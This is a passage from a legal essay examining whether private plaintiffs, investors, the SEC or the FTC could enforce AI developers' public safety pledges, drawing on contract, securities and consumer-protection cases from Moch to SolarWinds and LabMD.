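Contract law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a promise. If a man pays a florist to deliver roses to his sister, she may be able to sue when they don't arrive. Judges are much less willing to give the whole public such a right. In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (1928), a water company had agreed to supply water to a city's fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company did not provide enough pressure, and the owner sued. Judge Cardozo ruled that the company owed its promise to the city and not to everyone in it.

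The Supreme Court was equally strict in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal government that limited what they could charge certain clinics. A California county that ran some of those clinics sued, saying the companies had overcharged them. The agreements were meant to help clinics, but the Court held that the county could not enforce them. The agreements only repeated what a statute required, and Congress had left enforcement of that statute to the federal government.

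The clinics had a signed contract, a fixed price and a bill they could show was too high, and the nurse has none of these. The White House commitments were voluntary and the government paid nothing for them, so they were probably not contracts. An agency that wanted the public to be able to enforce such a promise could put it in a contract, for example when it buys access to a model, and state there that residents may sue.

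### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk had an advantage over the other plaintiffs who bought nothing, because he had given OpenAI money. He co-founded it in 2015 and put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He later sued, alleging that Altman and another executive had turned a charity for the good of humanity into a business without his knowledge. He mainly argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI therefore had a legal duty to use them for its original mission.

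Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to block OpenAI's conversion, calling it "a toss-up" whether such a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The trial did not settle that question. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued after the three-year deadline. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk called this "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

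The case therefore leaves open whether a donor can enforce OpenAI's founding promise. Even a victory for Musk would do little for the nurse, who gave nothing. Supervising charities is mainly the job of state attorneys general. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that, soon after the verdict, a coalition of OpenAI's critics asked California's attorney general to investigate a contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chip company in which several OpenAI leaders had invested.

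## Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission

The subscriber in the earlier example lost $12 a year, and the nurse lost no money. An investor in the same developer may have thousands or millions of dollars at stake, and federal law gives her remedies designed for people who lose money because a company lied. To win a private suit under Rule 10b-5, she must prove six things: a material false or misleading statement, intent to deceive, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, her reliance on the statement, a financial loss, and a causal link between the lie and the loss.

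Reliance is much easier to prove if the developer's shares trade on a stock exchange. Two of the best-known developers listed their shares in 2026.

### Which developers have listed, and what they told investors

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have been public companies for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, went public in June 2026. It raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It began trading on November 19 as a $1.5 trillion company, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

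OpenAI is still not publicly traded. In June it confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for an IPO with the SEC (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September Sam Altman ruled out going public in 2026, saying OpenAI had a lot to do first, including on safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement that describes its business and the main risks to investors. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and says that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures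 in place. It lists safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation as consequences, any of which "could adversely affect our business" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Anthropic's IPO filing applies financial materiality, treating a catastrophe as a danger to the company's earnings. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He believes Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will not slow the development of the most powerful models unless the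 whole industry does.

SpaceX's warnings about AI are more conventional. In its first public filing, SpaceX named California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and the European Union's AI Act as regulatory risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that SpaceX also warned of lawsuits and lost markets over sexualized images made with Grok. In its amended filing, the *S-1/A*, SpaceX acknowledges that failing to live up to its public statements about personal data could lead to enforcement or litigation. Failing to live up to a public safety pledge could have the same consequences.

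Warnings like these make it harder for investors to claim that a company hid the danger, but they don't protect a company that describes an existing problem as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google found a software bug that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that shareholders could sue, because a warning that something "could" happen can mislead people if it already has. An AI developer would face the same problem if it warned that its safeguards might fall behind its models when it knew they already had.

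### Applying Rule 10b-5 to a safety pledge

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer writes on its website in March that it tests every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, although it stopped in January. In June a retired teacher buys 100 of its shares at $100 each. In October a newspaper reveals that the testing has stopped, and the share price falls to $92.

The teacher can sue because she bought shares after the false statement. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), an antitrust settlement had required a trading-stamp company to offer cheap shares to shops that had used its stamps. One shop alleged that the company had made its prospectus deliberately gloomy so that the shops would decline the shares and it could sell them to the public for more. The Supreme Court held that only people who bought or sold securities can sue under Rule 10b-5. It worried that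 otherwise anyone could claim years later, with no evidence but their own word, that they would have bought.

The rule excludes the teacher's brother if he already owned shares and kept them because the pledge reassured him. It might not exclude the developer's own researchers, because courts have sometimes treated stock or options that an employee bargained for as a purchase. Someone who took a safety job because of a pledge and accepted part of her pay in shares might therefore qualify as a purchaser.

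A company that stops testing and says nothing about testing is usually safe from a Rule 10b-5 suit. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The teacher can point to a statement that was false when the developer made it. Her case would be weaker if the developer had posted the page a year earlier, when it was true, and left it online, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was accurate when made.

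She must also show that the developer intended to deceive or, in most courts, that it was reckless about the truth; carelessness is not enough. Under a 1995 statute, her complaint must contain facts that support a "strong inference" of that state of mind, and the Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that the inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The same statute generally prevents her from demanding the company's documents until the judge rules that her complaint is sufficient. She therefore needs leaked emails or former employees as witnesses before she can see the records that would settle the question. The developer might reply that the testing team knew about the change but that whoever wrote the web page did not.

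The 1995 statute also protects many company predictions if they come with meaningful warnings. It might cover "We will test every model next year" but would not cover "We test every model," because that describes the present.

The connection with securities trading is easier to show. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a mining company had issued a press release playing down a huge copper discovery. An appeals court held that a public statement is sufficiently connected with trading if investors could reasonably be expected to rely on it, even if the company itself was not trading. A listed AI developer's web page about model testing probably meets that standard.

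### Reliance on the market price

The teacher never read the page, which would probably end her claim in a consumer case. But investors can use the presumption of reliance from *Basic* if the statement was public and material and the shares traded in an efficient market, where prices quickly reflect public information.

Halliburton, an oil services company, asked the Supreme Court to abandon the presumption. The Court kept it in *Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014), usually called *Halliburton II*. But it let companies try to defeat the presumption before a case becomes a class action, by showing that the statement did not affect the share price.

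Investors often argue that a false statement kept a share price from falling, so the pledge need not have pushed the price up. That argument would answer one weakness in New York's case against ExxonMobil, whose share price did not rise when it published its climate reports. But the more general the statement, the harder this is to show. Goldman Sachs had told investors that its clients' interests always came first and that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Its shares fell in 2010 after the Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of misleading clients about a mortgage investment. In 2021 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic Goldman's statements were, because the news that drives down a price may be much more specific than the earlier statement. An appeals court ended the shareholders' class action in 2023.

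By that reasoning, a developer's claim to take safety seriously would be a poor basis for a class action even if news of a skipped test sent its shares down sharply. A claim that it tests every model would be a stronger basis, because it concerns almost exactly what the news revealed.

### A loss when the truth comes out

In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price for a share is not itself a loss, and that investors must show that the lie caused them an actual loss. Unlike the buyer of a mislabeled lock, who is injured as soon as she pays, an investor who overpays for a share can sell it at the same inflated price the next day. Dura's shareholders said the company had misled them about the prospects for approval of a new asthma device. When Dura announced that regulators would not approve it, the share price dipped, then almost fully recovered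 within a week.

The teacher's shares fell by $8 each. If an expert attributes $3 of that to a bad day for all technology stocks, she lost $5 a share because of the lie, or $500 in total. If she had sold in September, before the newspaper published its story, she could not have recovered any loss.

The share price might not fall when investors learn that a developer has broken a safety promise. Safety testing costs money and can delay products, and research on controlling future systems uses chips that could serve paying customers. Some investors would be pleased to learn that the developer had quietly cut back on both. Without a fall in the price, shareholders would have no claim, even if the lie was blatant and the danger to the public real. They would have a much stronger claim if the truth came out through a disaster. Several appeals courts let investors recover when a risk that the company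 concealed comes to pass and lowers the share price, even if nobody has formally corrected the statement.

### Buyers in a public offering

People who bought in the recent offerings may have an easier claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and usually doesn't have to prove reliance. The company can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the fall in price, but it bears the burden of proof. The 1995 statute's protection for predictions also does not apply to initial public offerings.

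The buyer must trace her shares to that registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This can be impossible once other shares have entered the market. Section 11 also covers only what the registration statement says or wrongly leaves out, so a false pledge in a blog post is not covered unless the company repeated it in the filing. This gives a developer's lawyers good reason to keep firm safety promises out of the filing.

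SpaceX's shareholders face another obstacle because the company's bylaws prohibit class actions in any forum, as Consumer Finance Monitor explains. Most shareholder disputes must go to the Texas Business Court. If a court issues a final ruling that a dispute does not belong there, the dispute goes to private arbitration. Only federal courts can hear Rule 10b-5 suits, so a shareholder might have to litigate over the right forum and then start again before an arbitrator, which few people would do for $500.

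The Securities and Exchange Commission had long discouraged such arbitration clauses. It changed that policy in September 2025 but took no position on whether courts should enforce them. The ban on class actions may be the weaker part of the arrangement, because there is little case law on whether a company can impose one outside arbitration. Lawyers told Law360 that investors would certainly challenge the arrangement, and that it could backfire by producing an impractical number of separate arbitrations (Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*). Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, does not let its companies force internal corporate claims into arbitration, although federal arbitration law might override that rule.

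### Investors in an unlisted developer

An investor in OpenAI cannot presume that the price of her shares reflected everything the company said in public, because the shares do not trade in an efficient market. The company and its investors negotiate the price in each funding round, and employees sometimes sell shares to approved buyers. She must therefore show that she knew of the safety pledge and that it influenced her decision.

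Before Anthropic listed its shares, Mowshowitz used prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to estimate that the company's value had fallen about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. An expert witness might cite such prices as evidence that investors cared about bad news, but a judge would probably not treat a prediction market as an efficient market in the company's shares.

Under *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972), courts can presume reliance if the case is mainly about the defendant's silence on a material fact it had a duty to disclose. This presumption would rarely help investors suing over a broken safety pledge, because a pledge is an affirmative statement.

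Large investors can protect themselves by contract. A fund that puts $500 million into a developer can ask for test results, require the developer to promise in writing that its safety framework describes its actual practice, and reserve the right to demand the money back if that promise is false. But companies often want a clause in which the investor agrees that it has not relied on anything outside the contract, which can defeat a later claim based on a blog post.

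OpenAI's compute pledge shows how difficult such a suit would be. About two months after it assured the senators in 2024 that it was upholding the pledge, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. If the assurance was false, an investor in that round would still have to show that she knew about it, that it affected her decision, and that the truth reduced the value of her shares. OpenAI's reported valuation rose sharply over the next two years, so she probably made money.

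The dispute over OpenAI's charitable mission could cost its investors more. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that complained about the Cerebras contract, has also asked California's attorney general to revisit the agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure. The coalition says in *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (Economic Security Project, 2026) that the matter will be a potential liability for current and future investors until he does. The coalition is campaigning against the restructuring and may exaggerate that risk, but if OpenAI publishes a registration statement, an obvious thing to check would be whether it warns investors about the risk.

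### Who gets paid after a disaster

On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, had told investors that it put safety first and had a better accident record than the rest of its industry. Its shares fell sharply after the explosion, and shareholders sued, alleging that Massey had concealed a long history of serious safety violations. The company settled for a reported $265 million.

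The miners' families recovered separately. Alpha Natural Resources, which bought Massey in 2011, reached a $209 million agreement with federal prosecutors that December. Most of the money was for fines, safety improvements and research, but $46.5 million was set aside for the victims, or $1.5 million for each of the 29 families and two injured survivors. The families also settled claims over the deaths, largely on confidential terms, so it is unclear whether they or the shareholders received more. To match the shareholders' $265 million, the families would have needed an average of about $9 million each.

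The shareholders' suit depended on what Massey had said about safety, while the families could sue over the deaths themselves. If Massey had broken the same promises but the mine had never exploded, the miners would have faced the same danger but had no comparable claim. The shareholders might still have had a claim, but only if the truth had come out some other way and lowered the share price.

The Google+ case is a cleaner comparison, because both settlements are public and nobody was physically injured. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay its shareholders $350 million over its silence about the bug. Users whose data the bug exposed had earlier settled for $7.5 million. Damages under securities law depend on the fall in a company's value, which for a large company can be billions of dollars even when each user's loss is trivial.

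If a developer went bankrupt after a catastrophe, the law would favor victims over shareholders. Shareholders' fraud claims would rank with their shares, behind the claims of people the developer had injured. But lenders with collateral would be paid before both groups, and there might be little left.

Prosecutors also charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, with lying to investors. After the explosion, the company had said that it did not condone safety violations and tried to follow the rules at all times. In 2015 a jury acquitted Blankenship of those charges but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor for which he spent a year in prison. The safety conviction depended on rules that the company was legally bound to follow, not on what shareholders had been led to think.

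### What the commission does not have to prove

The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce Rule 10b-5 without showing that any investor relied on a statement or lost money. It must prove intent or recklessness under that rule, but it can also use two parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act that require only negligence, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). Private investors generally cannot sue under those provisions. The ban on class actions in SpaceX's bylaws does not affect the commission, which is not a shareholder and never agreed to the bylaws.

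The Securities and Exchange Commission does not have to wait for a disaster or a fall in the share price before it sues, and the company does not have to be listed. In April 2025 the commission sued the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers completed by hand. An AI developer that lied about its safeguards while raising money could face the same kind of case.

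The statement must also be material to investors and connected with securities, for example through an offering or public trading.

The commission's case against Vale, a Brazilian mining company, met both requirements. In January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near the town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. The commission sued in 2022, alleging that Vale had manipulated safety audits, obtained fraudulent certificates that the dam was stable, and assured investors in its sustainability reports that its dams met the strictest international standards. The company and the victims were Brazilian, but Vale's securities traded in New York. The collapse had cut Vale's market value by more than $4 billion, so dam safety plainly mattered to investors.

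In 2023 Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement rested on negligence and false reporting, and the commission dropped its claims of intentional fraud. Two years earlier, Vale had agreed to pay the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais and other authorities about $7 billion for the social and environmental damage. The commission's case was useful as a precedent about safety statements in sustainability reports, but its settlement was less than 1% of the Brazilian one, and none of the money was for the families. The commission can distribute penalties to harmed investors, and any money it doesn't distribute goes to the Treasury.

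Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle similar charges. In response to the first of two 737 MAX crashes, which together killed 346 people, the company had assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it had already identified a safety problem with the flight-control software. Boeing was addressing passengers and airlines at least as much as shareholders.

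### The security page on SolarWinds' website

The closest case to an AI safety pledge concerned cybersecurity. In 2020 SolarWinds, which sold network software to companies and government agencies, discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. The commission sued the company and its head of information security in 2023. Among other things, it accused them of lying in a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which said that SolarWinds enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to sensitive systems. According to the complaint, one password was "solarwinds123", and employees had warned one another for years that the company did neither of these things.

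In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He treated the company's general boasts about security, in press releases, blog posts and podcasts, as puffery, but allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to continue. SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers. The judge answered that investors could read it too, and that false claims about access and passwords could matter a great deal to them because the company's business depended on customers trusting its software.

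An AI developer's page about its safeguards can make equally specific claims about what the company does now. The argument that security was central to the business would be stronger against a developer that relies on its reputation for safety to sell to hospitals, banks or governments than against one whose customers mainly want a cheap chatbot.

The court decided only that the commission had alleged enough to continue, so nobody proved that the page was false. In November 2025 the commission dropped the case, saying that it was using its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Other judges may follow the ruling but don't have to. SolarWinds' shareholders had already settled their own suit for $26 million.

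The end of the case also shows how much depends on the commission's priorities. Private investors can sue whatever officials think, but for a misstatement outside a registration statement they would have to prove intent. If the commission loses interest in statements about safety, a negligent misstatement of that kind may go unpunished under federal securities law.

### Suing over a public benefit corporation's duties

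Shareholders can also sue directors for neglecting safety, without proving that anyone lied. After a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people in 2015, a shareholder alleged that the company's board had no system for monitoring food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), because food safety was essential to an ice cream company. Any damages go to the company rather than the shareholder or the victims. Directors who set up a reasonable monitoring system usually win.

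Anthropic and OpenAI have an additional duty because both are Delaware public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". The nurse is arguably one of those people, but under Delaware law that does not give directors a duty to her, and only shareholders can enforce the balancing requirement.

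Even these shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At an unlisted developer worth $850 billion, 2% is $17 billion, so only a few giant investors could sue. At Anthropic, which is listed and has a market value of about $1.5 trillion, the threshold is $2 million, or roughly one 750,000th of the company. Two hundred people who each held $10,000 of its stock could meet it together. If OpenAI listed, its threshold would also fall to $2 million.

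Investors who met the threshold would still have little influence over the company. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company as long as they stay, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

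The nurses would also have to persuade a judge that the directors had failed to balance the interests. Under the statute, directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. If the board had read a report on the dangers of dropping a test, discussed it, and decided that the money was better spent on other safeguards, the nurses would almost certainly lose. They would have a better chance if executives had dropped the test to save money and the directors knew but never considered how this might affect people outside the company. A judge could then order the directors to reconsider the decision about the test, rather than the web page that described it.

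## What the Federal Trade Commission can do without a victim

In August 2002 the FTC accused Microsoft of overstating the security of Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one password. The agency did not allege that a hacker had broken in or that any user had lost money. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, said, "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act." Microsoft settled and agreed to make no more false claims about security, to run a proper security program, and to have an outside expert assess it every two years for 20 years.

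A developer that falsely says it tests every model for help with biological weapons has done something very similar, and no private plaintiff could easily get such an order against it. The subscriber would probably get a corrected web page, the nurse would struggle to get into federal court at all, and the retired teacher has no claim until the share price falls. The FTC can act without any of them because its test is whether a statement is likely to mislead people, not whether it already has. To file a complaint, the agency needs only "reason to believe" that the company broke the law and that a case would be in the public interest, though it must then prove the deception.

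The FTC doesn't have to show that the product is bad, either. In a 1959 television commercial, Colgate-Palmolive appeared to show its Rapid Shave cream softening sandpaper so well that a razor shaved it clean. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand. Rapid Shave could soften real sandpaper, but only after soaking it for about 80 minutes. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the hidden substitution was deceptive whether or not the cream worked as shown, because viewers believed they were watching proof. The Court compared the substitution to falsely telling customers that someone has certified a product. By the same reasoning, a developer that fabricates a safety test could not excuse itself by showing that the model was harmless.

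### The limits that remain

The deception must be "in or affecting commerce". Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a filing by a technology policy think tank, point out that the FTC's 2024 ban on certain kinds of impersonation left out lies that are not material to a commercial transaction. A web page aimed at a developer's customers would meet the commerce requirement. The FTC Act also exempts genuine nonprofits, but ICLE notes that AI providers don't typically qualify.

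The FTC judges a statement from the point of view of reasonable consumers, or of the particular group the company was addressing. This audience is wider than the one that can sue privately. It includes businesses, and it includes people who pay nothing, since some of the agency's best-known privacy cases concern free services such as Facebook. The free user whom Proposition 64 bars from suing is therefore part of this audience, but the nurse is part of it only if she is a potential customer.

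The public interest requirement comes from *FTC v. Klesner* (1929), which involved two Washington, D.C., shopkeepers who sold window shades under nearly the same name. The Supreme Court threw out the agency's case because the dispute was essentially private. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the public interest must be "specific and substantial". One of his examples, which fits the subscriber's $12 well, was a loss that is serious in total but too small for any one person to sue over.

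A lie about catastrophic risk would easily satisfy the public-interest requirement in *Klesner*, and judges now rarely second-guess the FTC on whether a case serves the public interest. But the danger to the nurse only helps the agency justify bringing the case. To prove deception, it still has to show that the lie mattered to customers.

### False claims to follow voluntary rules

The closest precedents to a safety pledge come from agreements on transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. European law restricts sending such data to countries with weaker privacy protection. Under the Safe Harbor program, which began in 2000, American companies could receive it if they certified to the US Commerce Department each year that they followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC could act against a company that falsely claimed to belong. Europe's highest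 court struck down Safe Harbor, and Privacy Shield replaced it in 2016. The court struck down Privacy Shield in 2020.

In January 2014 twelve companies, including three professional football teams, settled FTC charges that they had let their privacy certifications lapse while still claiming to be certified. The FTC acknowledged that the companies had not necessarily violated the underlying privacy principles. It did not have to find a European whose data had been mishandled or a customer who had overpaid.

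Those cases show that the FTC will enforce a voluntary public commitment without a victim. But they were unusually simple, because the Commerce Department kept a list and a company was either on it or not. Materiality was also easy to show, at least for suppliers to other businesses, because a European customer might need a certified supplier to send its data legally. A safety framework has no official list of members, and few customers need their supplier to have a framework to comply with the law.

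Nearly all of these cases also ended in settlements, so judges have hardly tested the theory. One exception is the case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that harvested Facebook users' data. In 2019 the FTC ruled that the firm had deceived people by claiming to participate in Privacy Shield after its certification lapsed. But the firm was bankrupt and did not contest the charges, whereas a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford to contest them.

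### The 2023 White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Journalists and advocacy groups called them unenforceable. Four days later, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* argued that they could be enforced, citing the Safe Harbor cases and others in which companies had falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own rules. It added that several developers had repeated the commitments on their own websites. It conceded that words such as "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway, but argued that some of the commitments were definite enough to enforce, including those on internal and external testing and on publicly reporting what a system can and cannot do.

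Suppose one of the seven wrote on its website in August 2023 that it was committed to having outside experts test its new models for biological risks. A year later it released a much more powerful model that only its own staff had tested. The company might argue that it meant the promise when it made it and later changed its mind. That argument could defeat a claim of promissory fraud, but it is weak against the FTC, which has brought hundreds of privacy cases by treating a policy that stays online as a claim about what the company does now. Customers would probably read a standing commitment to testing the same way.

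The argument is weaker for a company that made the commitment only to the president. An official is not a consumer, and the company could say it wanted to please the government rather than attract customers. The commitments were also narrow. Where they referred to particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and the other best models then available. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, which left the expiry date open to dispute.

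The Kelley Drye article was right about a specific commitment that a developer repeated to its customers, but its headline was too broad for the commitments as a whole. The article also predicted that the FTC "probably will" find ways to enforce them. More than three years later, the agency does not appear to have brought a case over them.

### Unfairness and people who are not customers

Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, which the FTC can challenge without a false statement. By statute, the practice must cause or be likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers". Consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. An unfairness claim is attractive in the nurse's case because the FTC could challenge the decision to stop testing rather than the web page that concealed it.

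The FTC can act even if the injured people never dealt with the company. Accusearch ran a website that sold people's private telephone records, which its researchers got by fraud or theft. Some victims faced stalkers, and others went to the trouble of changing phone companies. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the business was unfair, although the victims were not its customers. A year later, another appeals court ruled against a company whose software let swindlers print checks on strangers' bank accounts.

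It is less clear whether someone exposed to an AI catastrophe is also a consumer. The victims in those two cases were at least customers of a phone company or a bank, and the defendants had interfered with their accounts. The nurse would face danger simply by being alive. The statute doesn't define "consumers", so the FTC could argue that the word covers everyone, but a judge might suspect that this reading would turn the FTC from a trade regulator into a general safety agency.

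The FTC could partly avoid the problem, because a catastrophe would kill the developer's customers too. In the earlier illustration, an abandoned safeguard added a 0.1% chance of a million deaths, for an expected public loss of $10 billion. If a tenth of the victims were the developer's users, their share would be $1 billion. That could easily outweigh the benefit to consumers of skipping a test that cost $50 million.

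The requirement that injury be "likely" is a bigger obstacle. The FTC's best precedent is a 1984 decision about International Harvester, whose gasoline tractors could spray burning fuel at farmers who opened a hot tank. About 1.3 million tractors had seriously burned about a dozen people, one fatally, or roughly one injury for every 100,000 tractors. The FTC still found the injury substantial and the company's failure to warn farmers properly unfair. The nurse's added risk of dying, about 1 in 340,000, is not much smaller. But farmers had already been burned, while nobody has died in the AI disaster and probably nobody will.

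The FTC later argued, in its case against LabMD, that a large enough potential injury could make up for a low probability. LabMD, a medical laboratory, had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software. In 2016 a federal appeals court put the agency's order on hold and doubted this argument, writing that it did not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood". On that reading, a 0.1% risk would not count as likely, however many people might die. The court did not settle the issue when it decided the case in 2018.

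The current FTC is also wary of blaming AI companies for what their users might do. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of unfairly helping people produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented, arguing that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury and that the mere possibility of misuse is not enough (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). In December 2025 the agency set the order against Rytr aside. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) connects the decision to the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration told the FTC to review old investigations and orders that might unduly burden innovation.

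Using an AI model to help carry out a biological attack would also be misuse by a customer, so a developer would certainly cite *Rytr*. The FTC could reply that its complaint against Rytr did not allege that the company knew, or had reason to know, that its users would break the law. A developer whose safety framework describes how an attacker might use its model would have trouble claiming ignorance. Even so, the FTC's current leadership is much more likely to bring a deception case than an unfairness case.

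### An order first, a fine later

If the FTC proves a first deception under Section 5, it usually cannot impose a fine. Instead, it gets an order, typically lasting 20 years, that requires the company to stop. A company that breaks the order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

In 2011 Google settled charges that it had misused people's data when it launched a social network called Buzz, and it paid nothing. The next year it agreed to pay $22.5 million because it had violated the 2011 order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. That case also involved a false claim that Google followed an advertising industry code. Facebook also paid no fine when it settled privacy charges in 2012, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

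At a penalty of $50,000 a day, a false safety page that stayed online for a year would cost a developer $18.25 million, or about 0.002% of the value of an $850 billion company. The FTC could ask for far more by counting each misleading message separately. *Reader's Digest* broke an order by mailing nearly 18 million imitation checks and similar documents, and in 1981 an appeals court agreed that each one was a separate violation. But the penalty was only $1.75 million, about ten cents an item. Judges have a lot of discretion over penalties, so the theoretical maximum is a poor guide to what a company will pay.

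The FTC used to get refunds for consumers directly from federal judges. It won $1.27 billion that way from a payday lending business, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency had relied on allows only injunctions. The agency can still seek refunds if a company breaks one of its formal rules. It can also obtain an administrative order and then sue for refunds if the company's conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies can also agree to pay in a settlement. DiResta describes one from 2026 in which a media company was to pay $880,000 for falsely claiming that its advertising service listened to people's conversations. But refunds compensate consumers for a loss, so they again raise the question of what a broken safety pledge cost anyone.

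For a safety pledge, the terms of the order could matter more than money. Microsoft's settlement corrected its claims about Passport and also required a real security program and outside assessments. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require it to run the tests it had advertised and show the results to an independent expert, which would protect the nurse as well as the customers.

A developer that refused to settle might escape such terms. In 2018, the appeals court in the LabMD case struck down the FTC's order because its instruction to maintain a reasonable security program was too vague to enforce. An order to "maintain adequate safeguards against catastrophe" would probably be too vague too. An order to test, before releasing a model, whether it can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and to keep the results for five years, would be specific enough for a judge to tell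 whether the company had complied.

### The July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to ask for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological ends. President Trump had ordered the statement the previous December. Branch (2026) notes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the proposal came out within days of the Supreme Court's decision in that case, which concerned the president's power to fire FTC commissioners. Branch also notes that the proposal closely follows the administration's wider plans for AI.

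The FTC reasons that developers market their systems as tools for getting accurate answers, so customers expect the systems to be designed for accuracy. A developer that deliberately steers answers toward some other goal without telling customers may therefore deceive them, as Inside Privacy (2026) explains. Ordinary mistakes generally don't count as deception. Disclosure can solve the problem if it is prominent rather than buried in the terms of service. The FTC also suggests that Section 5 could override state laws that push developers to alter answers, and gives Colorado's AI law as an example.

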